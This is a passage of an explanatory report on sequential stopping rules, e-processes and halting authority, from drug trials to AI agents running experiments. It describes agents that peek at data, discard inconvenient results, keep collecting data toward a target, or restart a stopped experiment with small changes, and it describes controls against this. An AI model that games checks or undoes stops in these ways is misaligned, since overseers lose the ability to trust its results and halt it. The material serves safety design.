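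Both decisions would be correct, since the treatment works, but they would give doctors different estimates of how well it works. The estimated benefit was 32.5 percentage points at the first look, 26.2 at the second and 24.0 at the end of the trial. The true benefit was 15 points, so chance inflated all three estimates, the first one most.

Early stopping generally exaggerates effects, because a trial is more likely to stop when chance has pushed the estimate up. The textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* reports a simulation of trials with ten looks, Pocock's boundary and a true effect of 0.35 standard deviations. Among the trials that reached significance, the average estimate was 0.53. So a boundary can keep the false positive rate at 5% and still leave an inflated estimate. An agent that bases its next experiment on that estimate would expect too large an effect, and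 may then read an ordinary result as a failure.

The boundaries can also give different results at the final analysis, where a z-value of 2.2 would be a success under O'Brien and Fleming's boundary but not under Pocock's. The same value would be significant in a trial with no interim looks, so many doctors find it hard to accept that it fails under Pocock's boundary. According to the University of Washington slides, Pocock himself recommends against his procedure.

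The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which tested propranolol, a drug that slows the heart, in people who had survived a heart attack, shows a similar disagreement. In October 1981, at the sixth of seven looks, its monitoring board saw a z-value of 2.82. That was well past the O'Brien–Fleming threshold of 2.23 for that look, but below a Haybittle–Peto threshold of 3, which would have meant waiting. The trial stopped nine months early. The official summary, *The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial (BHAT)*, reports that 7.2% of patients died on propranolol and 9.8% on placebo.

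Pocock's boundary does have an advantage if the treatment works. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* compares both designs, using three looks, with a trial that has no interim analysis and the same 90% chance of detecting the effect. If the effect is as large as hoped, a trial with Pocock's boundary needs on average 72% as many patients, because it often stops at the first look, while one with O'Brien and Fleming's needs 80%. If the treatment does nothing, the figures are 114% and 101%. Pocock's boundary therefore suits an experimenter who expects to succeed and wants to use fewer units. Larsen and colleagues note that most ideas for changing a website bring no meaningful improvement. For an agent testing such ideas, the extra units used when ideas fail would often outweigh the units saved when ideas work.

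Trial statisticians are mostly cautious about interim analyses. *An Investigation of the Shortcomings of the CONSORT 2010 Statement* reviewed 68 trials with planned interim analyses, and three quarters of them planned only one or two. Of the 44 trials that reported their boundary, 27 used O'Brien and Fleming's or a close imitation. The other 24 of the 68 didn't report their stopping rule, so readers can't tell how much a positive result means. The current reporting standard, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, requires trial reports to explain any interim analyses and stopping guidelines.

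These trials might have needed fewer patients with a few more interim looks, but adding many more would have helped little. *Joint optimisation of interim timing and stopping boundaries in group sequential trials* (2026) searched for the timing and boundary that would need the fewest patients on average, and found that most of the saving came from the first five interim looks. Finishing sooner is therefore a weak reason to check constantly. A stronger reason is that an agent could damage a service between two planned looks.

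### Spending the false positive rate

Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's original boundaries require statisticians to know the number of looks in advance and space them equally. Committees can't always meet on such a schedule, and patients don't fall ill at a predictable rate. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed a more flexible method called alpha spending. Alpha is the false positive rate the investigators will accept, and they treat it as a budget. The protocol contains a function, instead of a list of thresholds, that gives the share of the budget they may have spent by any point in the trial.

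The most popular function imitates O'Brien and Fleming's boundary. For a 2.5% budget, the amount spent by the time a fraction t of the information has arrived is

α(t) = 2[1 − Φ(2.24/√t)]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. In a survival trial, t is the number of deaths so far divided by the number planned.

The University of Washington slides work through a trial that is due to end after 200 deaths. The first look comes at the 58th death, so t is 0.29 and the function allows a total false-positive chance of only 0.003%, which corresponds to a z-value threshold of 4.00. At the second look, after 110 deaths, the total allowed rises to 0.25%. The statistician uses a computer to find the threshold that gives a useless drug a 0.25% chance of crossing at either the first look or the second, which is 2.81. At the 200th death the whole 2.5% is available,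 and the final threshold is 1.97. If the second look had come at the 90th death instead, the statistician would have used the same formula with a t of 0.45.

Under this method the committee doesn't have to decide beforehand when or how many times it will look, but it must choose the times without regard to the results. Suppose the z-value is 2.7 when the threshold is 2.8, and the committee calls an extra meeting for the following week because the result is so close. The calculation no longer holds, because the committee would not have added that look if the drug had seemed to be failing. This rule would be particularly hard for an agent to follow, because its task is to choose the next step, and collecting a little more data is a natural choice when a result is nearly convincing.

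### Looking after every result

An anytime-valid test keeps its false positive rate no matter how often anyone looks at the data or why they stop. Researchers usually build one with an e-process, a running bet against the null hypothesis (the assumption that there is no effect).

The bettor starts with $1 and bets on each new result before seeing it. If the null hypothesis is true, the odds are fair, so the bettor can't expect to gain. If it is false and the bets are well chosen, the money tends to grow. The bettor's total at any moment measures the evidence against the null hypothesis. More formally, an e-process is a sequence of nonnegative numbers whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 at whatever point someone stops.

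The mathematician Jean Ville proved the key result in 1939. Ville's inequality puts a limit on how often a bettor can get rich by luck:

P(the e-process ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α, if the null hypothesis is true.

Suppose the bettor starts with $1 and will quit on reaching 1/α dollars, and let p be the chance of ever getting there when the bets are fair. A bettor who gets there has at least 1/α dollars, and one who doesn't can't have less than zero, so the average final sum is at least p/α. Fair bets can't turn $1 into more than $1 on average, so p/α is at most 1, and p is at most α. The experimenter should therefore use the same threshold at every look, stopping when the e-process reaches 20 for a false positive rate of at most 5%, or 40 for at most 2.5%.

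Suppose an agent changes how an online service handles its jobs. Normally 1% of jobs fail, and the engineers fear that the change will raise this to 3%. They can bet on each job by comparing how likely its result is under the two rates. A failure is three times as likely at 3% as at 1%, so each failure multiplies the evidence for the higher rate by 3. A success is slightly less likely at 3%, so each success multiplies the evidence by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. The bet is fair if the failure rate is still 1%, because the average multiplier is then 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.97/0.99 = 1.

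After 100 runs with 5 failures, the evidence is 3<sup>5</sup> × (0.97/0.99)<sup>95</sup>, or about 35. This is above 20, so the agent must stop. With 4 failures it would be about 11, and the agent could continue.

Because the test applies after every run, the order of the results can also matter. If all four failures had come within the first 72 runs, the evidence would have passed 20 at the fourth failure, and the agent would have been stopped there. Three failures within the first 17 runs would also have been enough to stop it. Engineers who looked only after run 100 would have missed the alarm in either case, although their false positive rate would still have been at most 5%.

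If the engineers don't know the normal failure rate, or if it changes from hour to hour, they can assign runs at random to the old and new versions and bet on pairs of runs, one from each version. If only the new version fails, they multiply the evidence by 1 + λ, where λ is the share of the bettor's money at stake, between 0 and 1. If only the old version fails, they multiply it by 1 − λ. Otherwise the evidence stays the same. When the versions are equally reliable, each is as likely as the other to be the only one that fails, so the bet is fair whatever the underlying failure rate.

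### The price of looking at any time

This freedom reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. Sokolova and Sokolov simulated 50,000 trials with response rates of 45% and 30%, up to 200 patients per group and 20 looks. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary detected the benefit in 86% of the trials, and the e-process in 72%. With five looks, the rates were 87% and 69%. The e-process detected fewer benefits partly because it was stricter than necessary. Its false positive rate with 20 looks was 1.2%, less than half the permitted 2.5%.

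The loss depends on the size of the effect. When the treatment raised the response rate from 10% to 30%, the e-process was only about two percentage points behind. With a small effect, it can need far more data. Sokolova and Sokolov also simulated a trial based on a large study of dexamethasone, a steroid, in which the death rate fell from 25.7% to 22.9%. The e-process would need about 3,500 patients per group on average to reach its threshold. With 2,000 per group, it reached the threshold in 31% of the simulations. Collecting the extra observations could take an afternoon on a busy website but might take years in a hospital trial.

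A badly chosen stake lowers the power further, so the engineers may miss most real effects, but it doesn't cause more false alarms. In the main simulation, the best value of λ was 0.31, which gave 72% power. Lowering λ to 0.10 cut the power to 12%, because the money grew too slowly to reach 40 within 200 patients. Raising it to 0.50 cut the power to 59%. The false positive rate stayed below 2.5% in every case.

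Sokolova and Sokolov also report that the ranking reverses when investigators look after every pair of patients. The e-process then detected the benefit in 75% of trials and the O'Brien–Fleming boundary in only 10%. This result is doubtful because their boundary had a false positive rate of 4.3% instead of the intended 2.5%. Their calibration must have gone wrong, perhaps because z-values are erratic when only a few patients have been treated.

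Standard theory also contradicts it. The spending formula in the previous part gives the chance that someone constantly watching a trial of a useless drug will have seen z pass 2.24/√t by time t. Constant watching therefore raises the required final z-value only from 1.96 to 2.24. A large trial with 90% power at a single look would still have about 88% under constant watching.

So constant looking is not by itself a reason to give up the older methods. But they require a planned end, because t is a fraction of the total, and the timing of the looks can't depend on the results. An e-process has neither requirement, so an experimenter can extend an inconclusive experiment, or stop for an unforeseen reason, and the limit on the false positive rate still holds.

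An experimenter can also run an e-process alongside an O'Brien–Fleming boundary. In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulated trial with all 20 looks, the e-process passed its threshold at the fifth look, after 50 patients per group. The trial's z-value was then 3.95, short of the 4.29 the boundary required, and it crossed the boundary one look later. By the end of the trial, the two methods gave the same verdict in 86% of the simulations with a working treatment. In nearly all the rest, the boundary detected the benefit and the e-process didn't. Investigators who use both must decide beforehand which one governs stopping, because stopping at whichever crosses first can raise the false-positive rate to as much as the sum of the two methods' rates.

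### The case for giving agents anytime-valid tests

Michael Lindon, who works at Netflix, argued in *ERCIM News* in July 2026 that autonomous agents need these methods. He starts with the canary test, which technology companies use before releasing new software. They give the new version to a small random group of devices, compare measures such as loading time with those from devices on the old version, and abort the release if performance gets worse. The longer a faulty version stays live, the more users it affects, so companies want to check continuously.

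When a canary test fails, an agent can use a language model to read the code changes and suggest which one caused the problem. The agent then edits the code and runs a new canary test, repeating both steps until the fault is gone. It could learn about users the same way, drawing a conclusion from one experiment and launching the next without waiting for an analyst.

According to Lindon, agents recreate three old errors: they peek at accumulating data, start follow-up studies because of borderline results, and report only the findings that survive. An agent can make these errors without intending to, because it is trying to find an answer and each error makes one easier to find. Supervisors therefore can't rely on good faith or on instructions to be careful, and need a test that remains valid despite the peeking.

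The argument for anytime-valid tests is convincing for a single experiment. An agent that reads every result and decides what to do next is bound to let those results influence when it stops. This violates the assumption behind alpha spending, but an anytime-valid test allows for it.

An e-process also helps with follow-up studies of the same claim. Suppose a first experiment ends with evidence of 6 and the agent, encouraged, runs a second on new users that ends with 4. The engineers may multiply the two, and the product of 24 passes the threshold of 20. With ordinary tests, the decision to run a second experiment because the first looked promising would distort the combined result. The two experiments must test the same claim, though. If the agent has redesigned the page in between, the product no longer answers a single question. (False positives that build up over many different claims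 need another kind of correction, which a later section covers.)

Lindon goes too far in calling formal statistical guarantees "the only protection available." Miller's advice to hide the estimate would also prevent peeking if software enforced it. A laboratory could withhold the comparison between groups until a planned look and then release it to the agent, much as a trial statistician does for a DMC. A confirmatory test on new data would catch many of the agent's earlier false positives, however they arose. Lindon also argues from the logic of the situation and doesn't measure how often agents stop too early or how much harm this causes.

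The better choice depends on who controls the data and how quickly they arrive. Google's aptamer project, with its ten-day rounds, would fit a plan with a few scheduled looks, and an O'Brien–Fleming boundary would give it more power than an e-process. In a canary test, results arrive constantly and a fault can hurt users within minutes, so monitoring can't wait for a scheduled look. Plans that assume few looks can therefore still work in slow laboratories, but anytime-valid tests are a good replacement for agents that run live services, where that assumption fails.

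### What the guarantee leaves out

Ville's inequality limits only false alarms, and only if the null hypothesis describes normal behaviour correctly. In the online service example, if the engineers took the normal failure rate to be 1% when it was really 1.5%, each bet would slightly favour the bettor. The chance of eventually stopping a harmless change would then rise from at most 5% to between 24% and 36%. Betting on pairs avoids this mistake, but it doesn't help if one outage hits several runs of the new version together, because the engineers would count the same outage several times.

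The stake must also be set before the result is known. An agent may adjust λ based on past results, but if it could choose the stake after seeing the next result, it could make any experiment look convincing.

Discarding data is an easier way to spoil the test. In the example with 5 failures in 100 runs, excluding one failed run as faulty would reduce the evidence from 35 to about 12, and the agent could continue. The laboratory agent in the previous section decided for itself which results to exclude. When an agent is monitored with an e-process, someone else should make that decision by applying a written rule.

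A valid test can also mislead if it measures the wrong outcome. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to people with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack because the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which were associated with sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared the drugs with placebo. By April 1989 it had recorded 48 sudden deaths and cardiac arrests, 35 of them among patients taking the drugs. If the investigators had monitored heart rhythm instead of deaths, they could have declared success using any of the methods in this section, even with the false positive rate controlled. An agent that monitors clicks or software errors could likewise conclude that a change helps users when it harms them.

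A test with a low false positive rate can still raise the alarm too late. If the failure rate in the online service triples to 3%, the test will need more than 225 runs on average to reach 20, and seven or eight of those runs will fail. If the rate only doubles to 2%, the bet is poorly matched to the problem, and the test will need more than 1,500 runs on average, with at least 30 failures. This delay may be acceptable for failed page loads, but it would not be if each failure were an injured patient.

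The engineers could lower the threshold to 5, which would stop the agent sooner but allow false alarms up to 20% of the time. The FDA points out that repeated checks for harm can produce false alarms just as repeated checks for benefit do, though trial committees usually accept weaker evidence when they stop for harm. The engineers can calculate how many false alarms and how much delay to expect from each threshold, but they have to decide how to weigh one against the other.

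## Halting rules: stopping for harm, for success and for futility

A stopping boundary is a threshold for evidence, and crossing it doesn't stop anything by itself. In the heart-drug trial, patients will keep taking the drug until someone acts on the z-value. A halting rule specifies the response to the evidence: what ends, how fast, what happens to patients already taking the drug, and what people must settle before the trial can resume. Halting authority is the power to carry out that rule, or to stop for a reason that no written rule covers.

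In a drug trial, statisticians calculate the boundary, the DMC makes a recommendation and the sponsor decides. An agent can end up doing all of this by default, as AutoDNA's planner did when it judged the yield and ended the experiment. The law doesn't yet settle who else should be able to stop an agent, so for now whoever deploys it has to decide. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the oversight duties in the European Union's AI Act are ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without people, and that regulators who monitor only intermittently lack the tools to intervene. The EU has also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

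### Why harm needs less proof

The FDA says it is usually appropriate to require less proof of harm than of benefit before ending a trial early. If a committee stops a trial too soon because the drug seems to work, doctors may prescribe a useless drug for years. If it stops too soon because the drug seems dangerous, patients may lose a useful treatment, but those in the trial are no longer at risk, and researchers can test the drug again in another trial. Continuing also teaches doctors less when a drug seems harmful, because they can decide to avoid it without knowing exactly how harmful it is, whereas they need a good estimate of a benefit to weigh it against side effects.

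The FDA makes an exception when a drug seems to be achieving its main purpose but a possible harm appears elsewhere. If the heart drug is preventing deaths but may also be causing strokes, stopping at the first sign of strokes could lead to more deaths than it prevents. In that case, the committee needs a more precise estimate of the harm.

A committee can also recommend steps short of ending the trial, such as excluding the patients most at risk, lowering the dose, telling participants about the new risk, or suspending enrolment until it has resolved a doubt. These steps need less evidence because a mistake does less damage. An agent's halting rule can include milder steps too, such as cutting the share of users who see a change while someone checks a suspicious result.

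### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The heart-rhythm trial from the previous section is a famous case of a treatment harming patients when almost everyone expected it to help. After a heart attack, patients with extra beats from the heart's lower chambers died at about four times the rate of those without them. Doctors were already prescribing two drugs, encainide and flecainide, to suppress these beats. DeMets and Friedman, in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, note that many people believed in the drugs although earlier trials had not shown that they prevented deaths.

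The trial also tested a third drug, moricizine. Researchers randomized only patients who had responded as doctors wanted when they tried one of the drugs, with their extra beats falling by at least 80%.

The investigators planned to test only for benefit, because they thought that proving harm was not the trial's purpose and that a monitoring board would be unlikely to let the trial run long enough to prove it. The board first met in March 1987, three months before enrolment began, and changed the plan. It cut the permitted false positive rate for benefit from 5% to 2.5% and added an equally strict boundary for harm. It called the harm boundary advisory because members did not want to be bound by it and might, for example, want to stop the trial before the results reached it.

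The table gives the number of sudden deaths at each important review. Some of the counts include cardiac arrests.

| Review | On drug | On placebo | What the board did |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1988, all three drugs | 19 | 3 | Continued, planning to meet in six months |
| The same date, with late reports added | 22 | 10 | Did not yet have these figures |
| April 1989, encainide and flecainide | 33 | 9 | Recommended dropping both drugs |
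| April 1991, moricizine, first two weeks of treatment | 12 | 3 | Continued, planning to meet in three months |
| July 1991, moricizine, first two weeks of treatment | 15 | 3 | Recommended ending the trial |

In September 1988 the board saw the results labelled Drug X and Drug Y, without knowing which was the placebo. It made no recommendation because only about 5% of the expected events had occurred. The results had already crossed the boundary for harm, but hospitals had yet to report ten events, seven of them in patients on placebo. By a simple calculation, z was about 3.4 on the figures the board saw and 2.1 on the complete figures, which would not have crossed the boundary.

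In January 1989 the trial's coordinating centre, which summarized the data every month, told the sponsor that the results had become more extreme. On 2 March the board learned which group was which. It asked for a check of the treatment codes and a search for unreported events, and the pattern remained. In April, when only 15% of the expected events had occurred, it recommended dropping encainide and flecainide. The sponsor learned of the recommendation the same day, and the investigators learned of it the next day. Regulators and the public were also told quickly, because many people outside the trial were taking the drugs.

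The final count was 63 deaths and cardiac arrests among 755 patients on the two drugs, compared with 26 among 743 on placebo. DeMets and Friedman describe all of these events as deaths in their text, but their table shows that doctors resuscitated eight of the patients.

The board kept moricizine in the trial because few patients had taken it and its results leaned slightly in its favour. It also recommended changing the design, because every patient had received an active drug in the short trial run before randomization and nobody could tell whether the drugs were causing the deaths in that period. Under the new design, some patients started on a placebo instead, and by comparing the two groups the board discovered that moricizine was dangerous in the first two weeks of treatment.

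Without its boundary for harm, the board would have had to decide how many deaths were too many after seeing them, when most cardiologists believed in the drugs. Other trials have found harm too. DeMets, Furberg and Friedman, in *Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention*, present nine trials in which the treatment proved harmful, eight of which ended early. People who deploy an agent are in a similar position to the investigators who tested the heart drugs. They give the agent a goal because they expect its changes to help, so they have to make a separate effort to define what would count as damage.

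### Stopping for success

Early stopping seems to exaggerate benefits in real trials, as it did in the previous section's simulations. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that addressed the same 63 questions and had not stopped early. On average, the relative risk (the rate of bad outcomes with the treatment divided by the rate without it) in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. So if the completed trials found that a treatment cut the risk by 20%, the stopped trials would typically find a cut of 43%. The gaps were largest when the stopped trial had recorded fewer than 500 events.

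Several statisticians objected that this comparison is itself biased. Scott Berry, Bradley Carlin and Jason Connor (2010), in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, pointed out that a trial joins the stopped group only if its results look very good. They likened this to moving patients into a trial's treatment group after they have done well. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* describes the same effect in a two-stage trial, where the estimate tends to be too high if the trial stops at the first stage and too low if it continues.

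Suppose many identical trials test a drug that works, each with about an 80% chance of detecting the benefit and one interim look halfway through, under O'Brien and Fleming's boundary. About 21% of the trials will stop at that look, and they will overestimate the effect by 68% on average. The rest will underestimate it by 9% on average. If the drug's true relative risk is 0.80, dividing the relative risk in the stopped trials by that in the completed trials, as Bassler and colleagues did, would give a ratio of about 0.84, even though the trials are identical. Averaging all the trials, weighted by size, gives the correct effect.

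Bassler's group replied that the problem remains when the benchmark includes the stopped trials, with a ratio of 0.85. They suspected that journals favour striking results, that an apparent success discourages further trials, and that some investigators apply stopping rules loosely. So sorting the trials by their results probably explains part of the original gap, but an early estimate still isn't safe to take at face value.

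The remaining dispute is about whether exaggeration is a reason to continue a trial. In another of the letters, Susan Ellenberg, David DeMets and Thomas Fleming argued that statisticians can correct the estimate, and that it would be wrong to keep giving patients an inferior treatment just to measure a life-saving benefit more precisely. Bassler's group considered early stopping ethically problematic when doctors need an accurate estimate and few events have occurred.

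Most current agents don't face this dilemma. Nobody is harmed if half of a shop's visitors see the old page for another week, so an agent can usually run a successful experiment to its planned size. If it does stop early, it should reduce its estimate of the effect before planning the next experiment. It should also keep its less impressive results, because an average of early successes alone would still be too high.

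### Stopping for futility

Futility means that an experiment is very unlikely to succeed if it continues. Stopping for futility spares participants a treatment that probably doesn't work, and it saves money. The usual tool is conditional power, the chance, given the results so far, that the final result will be significant.

Conditional power depends on what the statistician assumes about the data still to come, so the same interim results can justify either stopping or continuing. Suppose the heart-drug trial started with a 90% chance of detecting the benefit its sponsor hoped for, and its z-value halfway through is 0.5. If the drug is only as good as it has looked so far, conditional power is about 4%. If it is as good as the sponsor hoped, conditional power is about 51%.

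Biogen's trials of aducanumab, an antibody for early Alzheimer's disease, show how such a forecast can go wrong. The company ran two nearly identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with more than 1,600 patients in each. It stopped both in March 2019 after a planned futility analysis that pooled their data, according to *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer’s Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis*. Pooling the data makes sense only if the two trials are likely to have similar results.

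They didn't. About six months later, after analysing more data, Biogen announced that the high dose had met its main goal in EMERGE. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* reports that patients' scores on a dementia scale from 0 to 18 had worsened by 1.74 points on placebo and 1.35 on the high dose. In ENGAGE, however, the high-dose group did slightly worse than the placebo group, which *Is Aducanumab for LMICs?* gives as a reason for caution.

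One proposed explanation is that Biogen changed the protocol during the trials to let more patients reach the full dose. *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer's disease* reports that 29% of patients did so in EMERGE and 22% in ENGAGE. If the dose mattered, later patients would have done better than earlier ones, and a forecast based on early results would have been too pessimistic. But this explanation came after the results were known, and the difference between the trials may have been chance.

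Regulators also disagreed about aducanumab. According to *Conventional Versus New Treatment*, ten of eleven FDA advisers voted against it, the agency approved it anyway in June 2021, and European and Japanese regulators turned it down. The futility analysis incorrectly predicted that both trials would fail, but the drug may still be ineffective. Stopping the trials early made this harder to determine, because only 1,812 of the 3,296 patients completed them.

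An agent that abandons an idea for futility should record it as unproven rather than failed. The agent should also keep collecting results from the users or samples it has already exposed, if that is safe. A futility rule that covers several experiments at once needs particular care, because one bad result can end a promising experiment along with a hopeless one.

### Should the rule bind automatically?

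Committees treat boundaries as guidelines because a boundary covers only one of the many measures the decision depends on. In September 1988, a binding rule would have stopped the heart-rhythm trial on incomplete data, and the evidence would then have weakened as the missing reports came in. DeMets and Friedman also worry that a trial stopped on weak evidence may not change what doctors do, so patients outside the trial would keep taking a dangerous drug. But the drugs were dangerous, and a binding rule would have protected the trial's own patients seven months earlier.

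Success and futility rules also affect the false positive rate differently. Continuing a trial after its results cross the success boundary doesn't raise the false positive rate, but declaring success before then does. Statisticians sometimes set an easier success boundary because they assume that the trial will stop whenever it looks futile. If the committee then overrides the futility rule, the false positive rate will be higher than planned. Statisticians can prevent this by calculating the success boundary as if there were no futility rule.

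The argument for a binding rule is stronger when an agent runs the experiment. A DMC has no stake in whether a trial continues, whereas an agent with a target can usually find a reason to collect another hundred observations. Many of its experiments also have no outside audience to persuade, so there is less reason to let harm continue until the evidence is overwhelming. (Some harms also arrive too fast for people to discuss them, which a later section covers.)

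However, an automatic rule acts even when its data are wrong. It can't respond to a harm that nobody thought to measure, and it can be badly tuned, as the error trigger in the AWS demonstration may have been. Engineers who see too many false alarms may switch the rule off.

These are good reasons to let people stop an experiment that the rule would allow to continue, but weaker reasons to let the agent carry on after the rule has been triggered. If little would be lost by pausing, the agent should have to pause as soon as the rule is triggered, and a person can then check the data and restart the experiment if the alarm was false. If pausing is dangerous, the rule should instead require moving the experiment into a safe condition its designers chose beforehand.

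### An agent that can hold but may not stop

*PACE-SIMS* (Ievlev, Hare and colleagues, August 2026) puts much of this into practice. It connects a language model to a laboratory instrument that fires ions at a thin film and identifies the fragments that fly off. Each measurement destroys the spot it examines, so an agent that keeps going after a fault uses up irreplaceable material.

The agent drafts the plan, including the safety limits, and a researcher reviews it twice, first for its scientific purpose and then for safety. In the test run, the review caught a proposed limit on the sample stage's height that would have made every measurement position unreachable. The researcher then starts the run by hand. A separate control program pauses the experiment at each checkpoint, which in this run came after every measurement, and keeps it paused until the agent gives an explicit decision.

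At a checkpoint the agent can accept the measurement, correct a setting by a fixed formula and measure again at a spare spot, repeat the measurement once without changes, or hold the run and call the operator. Violating any hard quality criterion invalidates the measurement. Other criteria are advisory, and the agent judges whether a violation matters.

The run lasted 8.1 hours and included 35 measurements, of which the agent rejected and repeated five. Early on, the ion gun's output dropped. The agent repeated the measurement at a spare spot and got signals about 30% too low, so it paused the run. An operator realigned the gun, and work resumed 13 minutes after the failed repeat ended.

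This case is weak evidence for Ievlev and colleagues' claim that the agent's judgment did better than a fixed script. The plan already required a hold once the single retry had failed, and a conventional program they later wrote from the same criteria made the same decisions. The agent also traced the problem to the ion beam rather than the sample, which would help an operator decide what to fix, but the run could have stopped safely without that diagnosis.

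The agent can always hold a run, but it may end one only if the operator has authorized it to do so for that run. This restriction makes sense here because a hold already protects the remaining samples and is easy to reverse. A graceful stop completes the current step, while an immediate stop loses at most the measurement in progress.

Even a hold can damage other experiments. If researchers are measuring how atoms spread through a heated film, the atoms keep moving during a pause, and the result depends on when they take each measurement. Ievlev and colleagues would let such a series of measurements run uninterrupted and check it only at the end. This protects the data but would be a poor choice if the experiment could hurt someone.

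### What a stop leaves behind

A halting rule has to describe the state the system should end up in and the steps for getting it there, because stopping an experiment may not undo its effects and can itself cause harm. Turning off a feature flag restores a website's old code, but it doesn't recall emails, cancel mistaken orders or repair records that the new code has changed. In a laboratory, cutting the power may also cut the cooling to a reaction that is giving off heat. Patients who suddenly stop taking propranolol, the drug in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, can have chest pain or a heart attack, so doctors usually reduce the dose gradually.

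Stopping one experiment can also end others. According to *FDA-Approved Passive Immunization Treatments Against Aβ in Alzheimer's Disease*, Biogen's futility decision closed EVOLVE, a small trial of whether patients could safely continue aducanumab after brain scans showed certain abnormalities. The answer would have helped doctors when the FDA later approved the drug.

People may also draw too broad a lesson from a stopped trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors applied the heart-rhythm trial's result to many kinds of heart disease that the trial had not studied. An agent that plans its next experiment from a log of earlier ones could make the same mistake. The log should record what stopped the experiment and under which conditions, so that the agent can avoid repeating the harm without ruling out every similar experiment.

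The agent shouldn't be able to restart a stopped experiment, because that would let it undo the stop. In PACE-SIMS, only a person can end a hold. The restriction must also cover slightly altered versions of the experiment. Otherwise an agent could change one line of code after each stop and expose a new group of users to much the same fault.

### A halting rule for a shop's agent

Suppose an agent is testing a new checkout page for an online shop. Now 5% of visitors buy something, and the goal is to raise this to 5.5%. The guardrails are failed payments and double charges. The budget is 32,000 visitors per page and 14 days, which gives the agent slightly more than an 80% chance of detecting that increase. A complete halting rule could look like this.

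| Event | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The new page charges one customer twice | The flag service turns the page off and blocks unfinished payments on it | Automatic |
| Evidence of more failed payments on the new page reaches 10 | New visitors get the old page, and customers who are already paying may finish | Automatic |
| Guardrail data arrive more than ten minutes late | New visitors get the old page until the data are complete | Automatic |
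| Purchases rise sharply before the planned end | The experiment continues | Nobody may stop it for success |
| Halfway through, the new page's purchase rate is at least 0.13 points below the old page's | The agent recommends stopping for futility | Product manager |
| The visitors or the days run out | Everyone gets the old page, and the agent runs one final test | Automatic |
| Someone suspects a harm that is not on this list | The experiment pauses | The agent or any engineer on duty |
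| Someone proposes a restart, with or without changes | The page stays off until a written review explains the stop and confirms the repair | An engineer outside the product team |

The two guardrails need different amounts of evidence. A double charge has an obvious cause, so one case is enough to stop the experiment. Some payments fail on any page, so the rule for failed payments uses the previous section's e-process for pairs, with half the money staked on each bet. Stopping at a threshold of 10 gives a harmless page at most a 10% chance of a false alarm. Six failures on the new page and none on the old would reach that threshold.

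If the new page raises the failure rate from 1% to 3%, the rule will need about 470 pairs of payments on average to detect the increase, and about 14 payments on the new page will have failed by then. If that is too many failures, the shop can lower the threshold or begin with fewer visitors.

After any stop, the engineers refund wrong charges, correct the affected orders and contact the customers. A repaired page needs a new test, but its visitors count toward the original 32,000, so the agent can't get unlimited attempts by making small changes.

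The rule can still miss a serious problem. If blind customers can't use the new page with their screen readers, they will leave before paying, and neither guardrail metric will change. Any engineer may pause the experiment for that reason, but someone has to find the problem first by testing the page with a screen reader.

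## Independent review, and who may see results early

Under the shop's halting rule, an engineer outside the product team decides on restarts. That engineer may still own shares in the shop, answer to the same manager as the product team, or know about the experiment only from the agent's summary. A person can be independent in only some respects, so it helps to consider each one separately.

An independent reviewer has no financial stake in the result, no strong prior view of the treatment and no part in running the experiment. The reviewer gets the data by a route the experimenter doesn't control. The reviewer also has to be competent enough to follow the experiment, or they will end up relying on the experimenter's explanation of it.

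### How a monitoring committee stays independent

The FDA accepts that members of a trial's DMC receive pay for their committee work but advises against any other continuing financial tie to the sponsor. It also advises against such ties to the sponsor's direct competitors, since a competitor's consultant might gain if the drug failed.

The FDA also regards strong opinions about the treatment as a conflict of interest. A cardiologist who was sure that suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives would have been a poor choice for the board of the heart-rhythm trial. Board members may not help run the trial. They also don't decide whether a doubtful case counts as a heart attack, because they know how each group is doing.

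CTTI's *Data Monitoring Committees* (2025), a set of recommendations from a partnership that the FDA and Duke University founded, advises members to declare possible conflicts of interest at every meeting. It also advises the committee to meet somewhere neutral and not particularly luxurious.

Committee members also need expertise, and the people who know most about a disease have usually worked with the companies that make drugs for it. The FDA warns that too rigid a definition of independence would exclude them. CTTI would accept a minor link, such as having served on a committee for one of the sponsor's other drugs several years earlier, if the member discloses it.

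Splitting each meeting in two also eases the conflict, because the committee can learn from people with a stake in the trial without showing them the results. In the open session, the sponsor and investigators can explain the trial and discuss recruitment, missing data and other matters that don't reveal how the treatments compare. They then leave, and the committee examines the comparison in a closed session.

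The statistician who prepares that comparison is not a member of the committee and has no say in changes to the trial. CTTI recommends that this statistician's group receive data on a regular schedule from the start, not only when a meeting is due. The committee may also call an extra meeting or order an unplanned analysis without telling the sponsor. If the sponsor learned of a sudden request for a count of strokes, for example, it could guess that the committee was concerned about them.

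Still, the committee only advises the sponsor, which usually appoints and pays it. If they can't resolve a disagreement, the sponsor decides. CTTI says the sponsor should then send its reasons and the committee's written recommendations to the regulators and ethics committees, which may act on their own. The FDA can also ask for the committee's meeting records and data after the trial. Without this outside oversight, a committee would have little protection against a sponsor that ignored its advice.

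### Why the people running a trial don't see the results

Investigators who learned that the heart drug was doing better than the placebo might hesitate to enrol a patient who could be given the placebo. They might also judge a doubtful chest pain differently depending on which treatment the patient was getting. A sponsor who saw the drug doing worse might be tempted to change the trial's main outcome measure. The FDA observes that the people running a trial rarely need the interim comparison, and it treats even a comparison that labels the groups only as A and B as unblinded.

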